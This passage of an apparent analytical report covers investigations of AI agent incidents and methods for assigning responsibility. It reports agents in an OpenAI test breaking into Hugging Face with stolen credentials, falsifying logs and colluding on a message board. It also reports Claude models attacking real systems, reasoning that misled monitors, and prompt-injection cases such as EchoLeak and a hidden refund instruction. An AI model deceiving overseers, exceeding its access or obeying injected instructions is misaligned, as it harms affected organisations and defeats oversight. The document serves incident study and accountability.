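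OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this finding. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, whereas Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The statements may refer to different copies of the records or different runs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

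The best protection against falsified records is a second record that the agent cannot reach. In the Uber case, Volvo's own modules confirmed the car's speed and motion. Hugging Face's logs could serve the same purpose here. The transcripts are consistent with Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An investigator with both sets of records could try to match each action to a transcript, and any unmatched action would point to a missing transcript or a false entry.

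### Using one of the suspects as an analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that speed, three people reading ten hours a day for six days might have finished one transcript.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, which made its ordinary weaknesses as an analyst more serious.

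Some of its mistakes were simple. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice such errors and expect that others remain.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

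The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. Agents running on Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted, and reading about this might have made Sol more likely to protect the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed.

Spot checks by people helped only partly. The analysis agents chose many of the passages that the investigators read, and checking those passages could reveal what Sol had exaggerated but not what it had missed. To measure what Sol missed, people would need to read random passages from transcripts that it had cleared. If they checked 50 of the roughly 1,200 transcripts in which Sol found no falsified entries, and found such entries in two, that would suggest that about 48 of the 1,200 contained them. The overall share of transcripts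 with falsified entries would then rise from 7 to 11 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. The investigators could also have had another developer's model repeat part of the work, since it might not share Sol's biases.

Wijk and colleagues say that the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, which seems right. The messages and Hugging Face's own evidence support their broad findings, such as the existence of the message board and the attack, so these findings do not depend on Sol's judgement. Their account of why individual agents acted as they did is less certain.

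### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because an agent first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. These limits are sensible for an account of the attack, but they leave out the first message boards, which agents had used in training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

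The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions had OpenAI given them?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the test continue on 27 June, even though that decision was within the permitted dates.

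The investigators could not run the research model that had done most of the work, because OpenAI had shut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented outsiders from doing counterfactual replay with that model.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning text. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

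The investigators also wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stand by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, because readers could not have detected it from the text.

### Three kinds of cause

*Root cause analysis* traces an incident back from the immediate failure to the decisions behind it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of agent incidents into three kinds and specifies the records needed to test each. It adapts its approach from aviation and other industries that investigate human error.

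*System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the *scaffolding*, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Contextual factors* come from the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page containing hostile instructions. *Cognitive errors* are failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or carried out. Ezell and colleagues use this term for flaws in observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

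The framework helps to show which parts of the OpenAI incident outsiders could examine:

| Kind of cause | Possible cause in this incident | Records needed to test it | What the outside investigators had |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles | Training records, change logs, access to the model | None of these for the research model |
| Contextual | Impossible tasks; requests from other agents | Instructions, messages, records of the tools | Most of them, within OpenAI's dates |
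| Cognitive | Agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts | Reasoning text and actions | About 1,300 transcripts, some with gaps or false entries |

OpenAI's report gives its own account of the system factors. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible, and some agents completed their tasks by exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings. OpenAI's automatic grading rewarded this, which made the agents more likely to do it again. In one training run behind the research model, probing for weaknesses became more common, and unauthorised communication between agents became more serious but not much more frequent. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had little reason to invent an unflattering one. But the outside investigators could not check it, and changes in these two behaviours during training do not establish how much either contributed to the attack.

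The three kinds of cause also suggest different remedies. OpenAI could remove impossible tasks from the test fairly easily, but a model that has learned to break rules when it gets stuck will meet other impossible tasks. To correct that tendency, OpenAI would have to change how it trains its models.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information. Nobody could tell from the public evidence whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or had recognised them as hostile and obeyed anyway. Those failures need different fixes, and investigators would need Copilot's reasoning text to distinguish them. They would have to treat that text with caution, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect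 how it reached its answer.

The paper recommends that developers keep complete logs for a standard initial period, and longer if someone reports an incident or the agent does risky work such as handling money. Developers should also record what changed in each new version. An incident report should name the exact version and settings, and include logs with personal details removed. Investigators of a severe incident may also need access to the model itself.

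These recommendations would have helped in the OpenAI case, but they mostly depend on the logs being accurate. When an agent can reach the computer that records its actions, the developer also needs to store a copy of the logs somewhere the agent cannot reach.

### Replay and revision at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents the same summer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The instructions had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left Claude connected. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that changed both the number of incidents and the explanation.

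The number of known incidents rose to four. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a group of tests with internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, before its outside inquiry began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter selected. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

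In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning text repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September, it had concluded that the reasoning was biased, because Claude had dismissed plenty of evidence that the systems were real. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

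Replay was an important reason for this change. Anthropic still had the models, so it could restart them partway through the original transcripts, edit the evidence given to them and see whether their actions changed.

| Model | What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the systems were real | Little change; only unambiguous evidence made it stop |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Far fewer attacks |
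| Internal research model | Whether it would stop again, as it had in the real incident | It continued the attack in most reruns |

If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked only because it took the systems for a simulation, clearer signs that they were real should have made it stop more often. The research model's behaviour varied from run to run, and the real incident had apparently ended well by luck, so one rerun is not enough.

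Replay is more informative here than in the Raine case because the models were interacting with computers, whose responses researchers can record and edit. It still has limits. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. The newer models took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5, but only after writing that the surroundings were simulated. This time the surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not predict how the models would act on real systems.

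Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning text after the event. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Sol's charitable summaries at OpenAI were a similar failure. An AI reviewer should therefore judge an agent's actions before reading the agent's explanation of them.

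Anthropic could also examine its training records, but it found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during training without becoming more common as training progressed. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it had looked less closely at the fourth incident, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can at least check its interpretation of the most serious case.

### Voluntary access and legal powers

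METR proposed rules for such investigations shortly before its staff first went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents misbehave, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. These researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A full investigation might take weeks or months.

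OpenAI's arrangement provided interviews and many transcripts, but no access to the main model or the training data. The agreement Anthropic announced in September goes further. It gives METR eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

Critics object that companies should not set the terms of investigations into their own models. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outside investigators, but complain that the company that built the model chose them and decided what they saw. A letter from the Office of Representative Casar describes them as "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. CyberScoop reports that Senator Josh Hawley faulted OpenAI for giving them limited visibility and demanded its internal communications.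 OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

Common Dreams reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. It could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR. They would limit its investigations to serious incidents that meet clear criteria, and have the law protect some confidential information. They point out that the only people known to have examined the OpenAI incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

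The investigators defend voluntary access on the grounds that it was quick and gave them a good deal of information. Wijk and colleagues published within seven weeks of the attack, while the NTSB took 20 months over the Uber crash. OpenAI answered their questions, invited them back twice and supplied more data when they found gaps. If harsh treatment made companies regret such invitations, the next incident might have no outside investigation. But according to Jackson and Ford, Cotra herself has said that the public should not have to rely on companies volunteering.

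The case for legal powers is stronger. The argument about discouraging companies applies only while they are free to refuse. An agency could also have examined the warnings from May and June, which OpenAI had the most reason to keep out of an inquiry. It would still need the company's help to understand the system, as the NTSB needed Uber's, and would still have more transcripts than people could read. A quick voluntary inquiry could run alongside a slower official one, provided the company had to preserve the evidence for both.

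In autumn 2026 both companies announced longer-lasting arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

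Assessors already inside a company could start soon after an incident, before logs expire, and would not have to learn its systems from scratch. The end of Anthropic's veto is also an improvement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the earlier terms and relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have blocked the review entirely, although it made no redactions.

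Giving investigators greater access does not necessarily let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal information to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that disclosure could help competitors. Readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence. After an incident that harmed someone, a court or regulator would need to see the unredacted version, and neither company's arrangement can replace the legal power to demand it.

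## Dividing responsibility between components and parties

An investigator may have complete records and good evidence that a system deviated, and still not know which part of it caused the harm or who is responsible for that part. Often several components and people have failed at once. The way to separate their contributions depends on the evidence. For a single event, the investigator can work out what would have happened without each failure. For a raised error rate, they need statistics. If the software still exists, they may be able to run it again.

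### Actual causation

The usual test of a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. This test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so by the usual test Suzy's throw did not cause the break.

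The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined *actual causation* to handle such cases. The investigator represents each relevant event as a variable and writes equations for how the variables affect one another. A factor is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. Both the factor and the harm occurred.
2. Some setting of the other variables, which may differ from what happened, makes the factor decisive, so that the harm occurs with it and does not occur without it.
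3. The factor includes nothing unnecessary.

Suzy's throw passes because it is decisive if Billy does not throw. The second condition also requires that the harm still follow from the factor when the investigator restores the events between them to what really happened. Billy's throw fails this requirement because his rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown and his rock had still not hit it, the bottle would have survived, so his throw was not a cause.

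Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility* measures how close a cause came to being decisive. It equals 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any of the winner's six voters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch before one vote matters, so each has a degree of 1/6.

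Suppose that a hospital patient with sepsis gets antibiotics too late, after three failures. The developer of a prediction model has released a faulty update, so the model scores the patient too low to trigger an alert. The hospital has routed the ward's alerts to a pager that nobody carries. A nurse then skips a check that would have found the infection. The patient would have been treated in time if either an alert had reached staff or the nurse had done the check.

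| Party | Failure | Other changes needed first (*k*) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Faulty update | 1 (the pager) | 1/2 |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Unused pager | 1 (the update) | 1/2 |
| Operator (the nurse) | Skipped check | 0 | 1 |

These degrees are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 2 here and to 11/6 in the unanimous vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all". In its example, two people control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and both back the winner. The smaller block could never have changed the result alone, but it has a degree of 1/2 because it would matter if the larger block split evenly. A court that divided compensation in proportion to these degrees could treat a minor contributor harshly.

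A party's degree of responsibility can also fall because somebody else was careless. If the hospital had used a working pager, the same faulty update would have had a degree of 1 instead of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that under American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility often does not shrink because another also caused the injury. The victim may be able to recover the full sum from whichever wrongdoer can pay.

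The measure works better for describing safeguards. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to assess fault tolerance, because in a robust system no single component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. In the hospital, two hidden failures had left the patient's safety dependent on one person.

The degree of responsibility also depends on which variables the investigator includes and which settings they allow. Suzy's degree is 1 if the investigator may suppose that Billy's accurate throw missed, and 1/2 if not. In the hospital case, an investigator who added a variable for staffing might find that managers had given the nurse too many patients to check, and the managers' decision would then also have a degree of 1. Experts for opposing sides could defend different models, so an investigator should publish the variables and equations with the result.

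Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, to account for what people knew. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations a person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

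If the nurse had good reason to believe that the alerts caught 95 per cent of patients with sepsis, her degree of blame for skipping the check on such a patient is 0.05. If she knew that they missed 67 per cent, as Epic's first model did at Michigan, her degree of blame is 0.67. A lawyer could also argue that she should have known the miss rate. The formula doesn't specify whether to use her actual beliefs or the beliefs she ought to have had, and Chockler and Halpern point out that legal theories differ on this.

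### Probability of causation

Many harms leave no chain of events to analyse. Suppose an update raises a diagnostic model's error rate from 2 to 5 per cent. Among 1,000 patients, 50 now receive a wrong result, and about 20 would have received one without the update. The *probability of causation* is the share of errors in excess of the old rate, which is (5 − 2) ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. If the developer had promised a rate of no more than 2 per cent, the risk envelope already allowed for the other 40 per cent of errors.

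Nobody can tell from these figures which patients belong to which group. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, explain that researchers only ever observe one outcome for each person, the one with a treatment or the one without it, so they estimate average effects across a population. Applying the 60 per cent to one patient requires four assumptions:

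1. The patients before and after the update were comparable, and nothing else changed the error rate.
2. The update never prevented an error that the old version would have made.
3. The patient was typical of the group.
4. Both error rates are accurate.

If the second assumption is false, the figure is too low. If the update corrected 10 of the 20 old errors and introduced 40 new ones, there would still be 50 errors in total, but the update would have caused 80 per cent of them.

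The third assumption is often the weakest. Suppose that the update mishandles missing blood tests and changes nothing else:

| Patients | Errors before | Errors after | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with a missing blood test | 4 | 34 | 88% |
| 800 with complete records | 16 | 16 | 0% |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 60% |

The figure of 60 per cent is correct for the whole group but not for any individual patient in it. An investigator should therefore compare a patient with the most similar patients available, although rates from smaller groups are less certain. The overall figure is also uncertain. If each rate comes from 1,000 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the excess share is about 33 to 76 per cent.

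This uncertainty matters because civil courts commonly ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. With an excess share of 60 per cent, all 50 patients could win, including the 20 whom the update did not affect. If the rate had risen only to 3.9 per cent, the excess share would be 49 per cent, and all 39 patients could lose, although the update had harmed 19 of them.

Paying each person in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused their harm avoids both results. In an example that Chockler and Halpern adapt from the statistician Glenn Shafer, a farmer's insecticide raises the chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and a cold costs $300. A third of the colds are then due to the insecticide, so the farmer owes $100 to each neighbour who catches one. With 100 neighbours, he would expect to pay 30 of them a total of $3,000. That equals the cost of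 the ten extra colds, but most of the money goes to people he did not harm.

### Questioning a decision program

An investigator can avoid relying on group averages if the program that made the decision is available to answer questions about the individual case. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool called soid for this purpose. The investigator takes the program's code and the log of what it perceived at the critical moment, then asks one of three kinds of question:

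- **Factual:** did the program do this?
- **"Might":** is there any situation, within a stated range, in which it would have done this?
- **"Would":** would it have done this in every situation within the range?

The tool finds every path the program could take under the stated conditions and translates these paths into logic. A solver then proves the answer. If the answer to a "would" question is no, the solver also gives a counterexample.

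Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way entered a junction because it had perceived another car signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on and they collided. The researchers had trained three versions of the car's decision model. They penalised the "standard" one heavily for crashing, rewarded the "impatient" one only for speed, and rewarded the "pathological" one for causing crashes. All three behaved identically in the accident, but their answers separated them:

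| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it enter the junction? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Might it have waited if the other car had signalled differently? | Yes | No | No |
| Might it have waited if the other car's position had also been different? | Yes | No | Yes |

A car that ignores signals but waits when the other car is in certain positions may be waiting for a chance to hit it. Each question about signals took about eight seconds, and each question about position took two to five minutes.

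The proof covers every situation in the stated range, whereas ordinary tests cover only those that someone tried. It also covers the whole program, including the code around the learned model. In a second test, a program written for kilograms and metres calculated body mass index from pounds and inches, so an index of 30 would have come out as about 0.04. The learned model was correct, but the program classed a patient as low risk. The investigator asked whether any weight would have produced a high-risk result, and soid took four seconds to find one. Someone who examined only the learned model might have missed the error in the surrounding code.

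Soid can prove what a program would have decided but not what would have happened next, because it does not model how other drivers would have reacted. It also requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and it did not support the deep neural networks that modern driving systems and language models rely on. The tool assumes, and cannot check, that the code and logs match those in the real event. Judson and colleagues' claim that a human witness can lie but "the car cannot" is true only if they do match.

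### Replaying a language model

An investigator can remove most of the randomness from a language model's answers by setting it to always pick the most likely word, but a hosted model's answers can still vary. *11th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

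Agents that use tools are even harder to replay. An investigator can feed an agent the responses it originally received from a website or database, but only while it makes the same requests, because no responses were recorded for any others.

One solution is to rerun the agent many times with and without the suspected cause and compare how often the harm occurs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. Suppose the agent issues the refund in 18 of 20 reruns with the instruction (90 per cent) and in 3 of 20 without it (15 per cent). The excess share is (90 − 15) ÷ 90, or 83 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the diagnostic model, but it compares reruns of the same conversation, so the investigator does not have to assume that the case was typical.

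Finding the step that mattered is harder. Shah's method keeps the agent's actions before a given step, then lets the agent choose again at that step and continue. Because the agent also makes all its later choices again, even a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which choosing again still makes a significant difference. For the refund, this is the step where the agent decided to issue the refund, before the step where it issued it.

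If a failure required two bad steps, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. Shah instead divides the effect between the two steps using Shapley values, the same method used to divide up a fall in a hospital model's accuracy. In an artificial example with a true total effect of 0.91, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the right steps and almost nothing to a third. Shah checked the method only on small artificial systems with known causes. The method also excludes real tools that have lasting effects, because a rerun could repeat those effects, for example by issuing a second refund.

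Before relying on a replay, an investigator needs to compare it with the original run, because replays can agree with one another and still differ from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each one with a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the environment's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. When the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

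To measure the full effect of an agent's mistake, investigators may need to restore its environment as well as edit its history. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake and later gives a customer wrong information. If an investigator removes the mistake from the transcript but the file is still missing, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. The investigator has to restore the file too, or restart from before the deletion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that exact replay may be impossible with hosted models. In that case, investigators should first measure how closely repeated runs from the restored state match unedited ones.

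### Finding the failing agent automatically

Rerunning every step of a long transcript takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried using a language model to read the transcript and identify the source of the failure. The standard test since 2025 has been Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents. Automatically assembled groups produced 126 of them, and a hand-built system called Magentic-One produced 58. For each run, human experts agreed on which agent was responsible and which step was decisive, meaning the earliest step whose error led to the failure. A method scores one point for naming the right agent and another for naming the right step.

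Early results were poor. The best methods in the original study named the right agent a little over half the time, and Shah puts the best accuracy for the step at about 14 per cent. *AgenTracer* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, generally scored below 10 per cent. Its own much smaller model, trained specifically to trace failures, beat large commercial models by up to 18 per cent. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) improved on these results by turning the transcript into a graph of causes before searching it:

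| Source of the failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically assembled groups | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| Hand-built system | 77.6% | 29.3% |

The last figure represents 17 of 58 runs, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 19 to 42 per cent. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that models' internal activity contains more information about the failing step than their answers do, which suggests that accuracy could improve.

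If different companies supplied the agents, even 77 per cent accuracy would mean blaming the wrong agent, and perhaps the wrong company, almost a quarter of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which part of a transcript a person should read first, but not to assign liability. *DeFA* (2026) also reports how often a method's answer falls within one or three steps of the correct one. An answer that close helps an engineer find a bug, but a nearby step may have been taken by another company's agent.

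The experts who labelled Who&When also worked from transcripts, which is a more basic problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell just by reading whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. In their example, from a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks came through responses from online services, but the designers had used that route in 84.6 per cent of the tasks that the researchers could classify. The first figure is therefore not evidence that the route is especially dangerous.

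*Who&When Pro* uses failures whose cause is known. Its designers created 12,326 of them by replaying successful runs up to some step, inserting an error there and letting the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so each labelled cause has been tested. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one of the benchmark's eight text systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops where the error was inserted, a clue that a real failure would not usually leave.

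Real failures often have several causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a set of 289 runs for which experts were allowed to give different answers about what caused the failure, because more than one may be reasonable. A tool that must name a single step would hide such disagreement from an investigator.

Some newer tools use experiments to identify the step responsible for a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, then reruns everything after it. If any correction makes the run succeed, the method treats that step as responsible. This is better evidence than a reading of the transcript, but it can identify the wrong step. A sufficiently careful final check could make almost any run succeed, so the method may attribute an error to the agent that made the check when another agent introduced it much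 earlier.

*Verifying the Verifiers* addresses the simpler question of whether an agent failed at a programming task or the task was defective. Its best system, which could run code and tests, agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models tended to attribute failures to the task when the agent was at fault. That bias would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where investigators had to separate the effect of impossible tasks from the agents' own tendencies.

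### Causing harm and being answerable for it

None of these methods can settle who should answer for a harm. In a collision, the pedestrian's decision to cross the road may be as much a cause as the software's failure to brake. Chockler and Halpern consider a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, the maximum, but he may have no blame. Who should answer also depends on each person's duties, what they could have foreseen and how much power they had to prevent the harm.

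Causal measures also tend to single out whoever acted last, because that person could often have prevented the harm alone. The nurse and the Uber operator were both in this position. The nurse had a duty to make the check, but she could not have known that the alerts had failed and may have had too little time. The hospital could have found the unused pager by sending one test alert. The developer could have tested the update before releasing it, and was the only party able to protect every other hospital that used the model. Judged by duty, foresight and power, both organisations have more to explain than the nurse, although each has half her degree of responsibility under the causal measure.

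The law sometimes disregards a cause altogether. Chockler and Halpern take an example from the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, in which one person drops a lit cigarette near a forest and another deliberately pours oil on the dying flame. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second person caused the forest fire. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the first person may also be a cause if the second would not have acted without seeing the flame. A similar question arises when an attacker hides instructions in an email and an AI assistant follows them. The attacker acted deliberately, but the developer may have had a duty to guard against that kind of attack, so the attacker's intention should not automatically excuse the developer.

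The best argument for causal analysis is that it narrows the list of people who might have to answer for the harm. In the body mass index example, it rules out the supplier of the learned model and points to whoever connected that model to data in the wrong units. A party whose failure had no effect on the outcome may still have to explain it to a regulator, but has a good defence against a claim for compensation. Judson et al. (2024) describe soid's findings as support for a human judgement, which can then justify holding an owner or operator responsible. Their earlier paper calls a finding that a program was reckless "only the start", because what should follow is a question of policy.

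This defence holds only if the investigator starts with a complete list. An analysis that includes the nurse's missed check but omits the decision about how many patients to assign her will narrow the inquiry to the wrong person.

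## What the law requires to be recorded, reported and proved

Every method for dividing responsibility depends on records, and a company can usually delete its records unless a law requires it to keep them. The European Union has rules for AI that cover logs, incident reports and proof in court. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Three states require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, and people harmed by other systems mostly have to rely on ordinary lawsuits.

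A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose that in January 2028 a company (the developer) starts selling software in which a language model reads a transcript of each emergency call and suggests how urgent it is. A dispatcher (the operator) at an ambulance service (the deployer) accepts or changes the suggestion. The company updates the model on 1 March. On 8 March, a woman calls because her husband is sweating and has pain in his jaw, which can be signs of a heart attack. The software ranks the call as low priority, the dispatcher accepts the ranking, and the man dies before an ambulance arrives.

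### The death under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include software that ranks emergency calls. Developers must build these systems to record events automatically for as long as they are in use. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as one on data protection, sets a different period. Developers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale.

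The logs must help people recognise risks and monitor the system, but the Act specifies their minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A log of times and rankings might therefore be enough for the emergency-call software to comply with the Act. An investigator would also want the call transcript, the model version, its system prompt and a record of what the dispatcher saw.

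After selling the system, the developer must collect and analyse data on how well it performs throughout its life. For this software, a good monitoring plan would include a count of callers ranked as low priority who turned out to have an emergency. The European Commission was going to impose a standard form for these plans, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, replaced that form with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027.

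The developer must also report serious incidents to a national regulator. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of this rule, requires a report as soon as the developer has established that the system probably contributed, and sets these outer limits:

| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of EU law | 2 days |
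| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The limits run from the day the developer, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The ambulance service would know about the death within hours but might not know that the software had contributed. As with the sepsis model's missed cases, a wrong ranking would look like an ordinary delay. A serious incident is defined as one that the system led to, directly or indirectly, so the company could argue that the limit runs only from the day someone notices the connection. If a routine review found the error on 20 March, the report would be due by 30 March. The company could send an incomplete report first, and the regulator would then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

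Once it has reported, the developer must investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later evaluation of the causes. This is narrower than a duty to preserve evidence, because it mentions only investigations and ends once the developer has told the authorities. The company's most urgent task would be to withdraw the March update, and if it kept no copy of that version, nobody could rerun the call. It could easily save the model, the system prompt and the settings before restoring the old version, but Article 73 does not explicitly require that.

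If the same company made both the software and the language model, it would report to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse, of up to 5 per cent of their average daily income or turnover. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that several member states had yet to appoint their national regulators.

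### Which duties apply now

The July 2026 amendments postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Keep logs of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws |
| Monitor high-risk systems after sale, report serious incidents and leave the system unaltered until the authorities know | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably with no effect until the high-risk rules apply |
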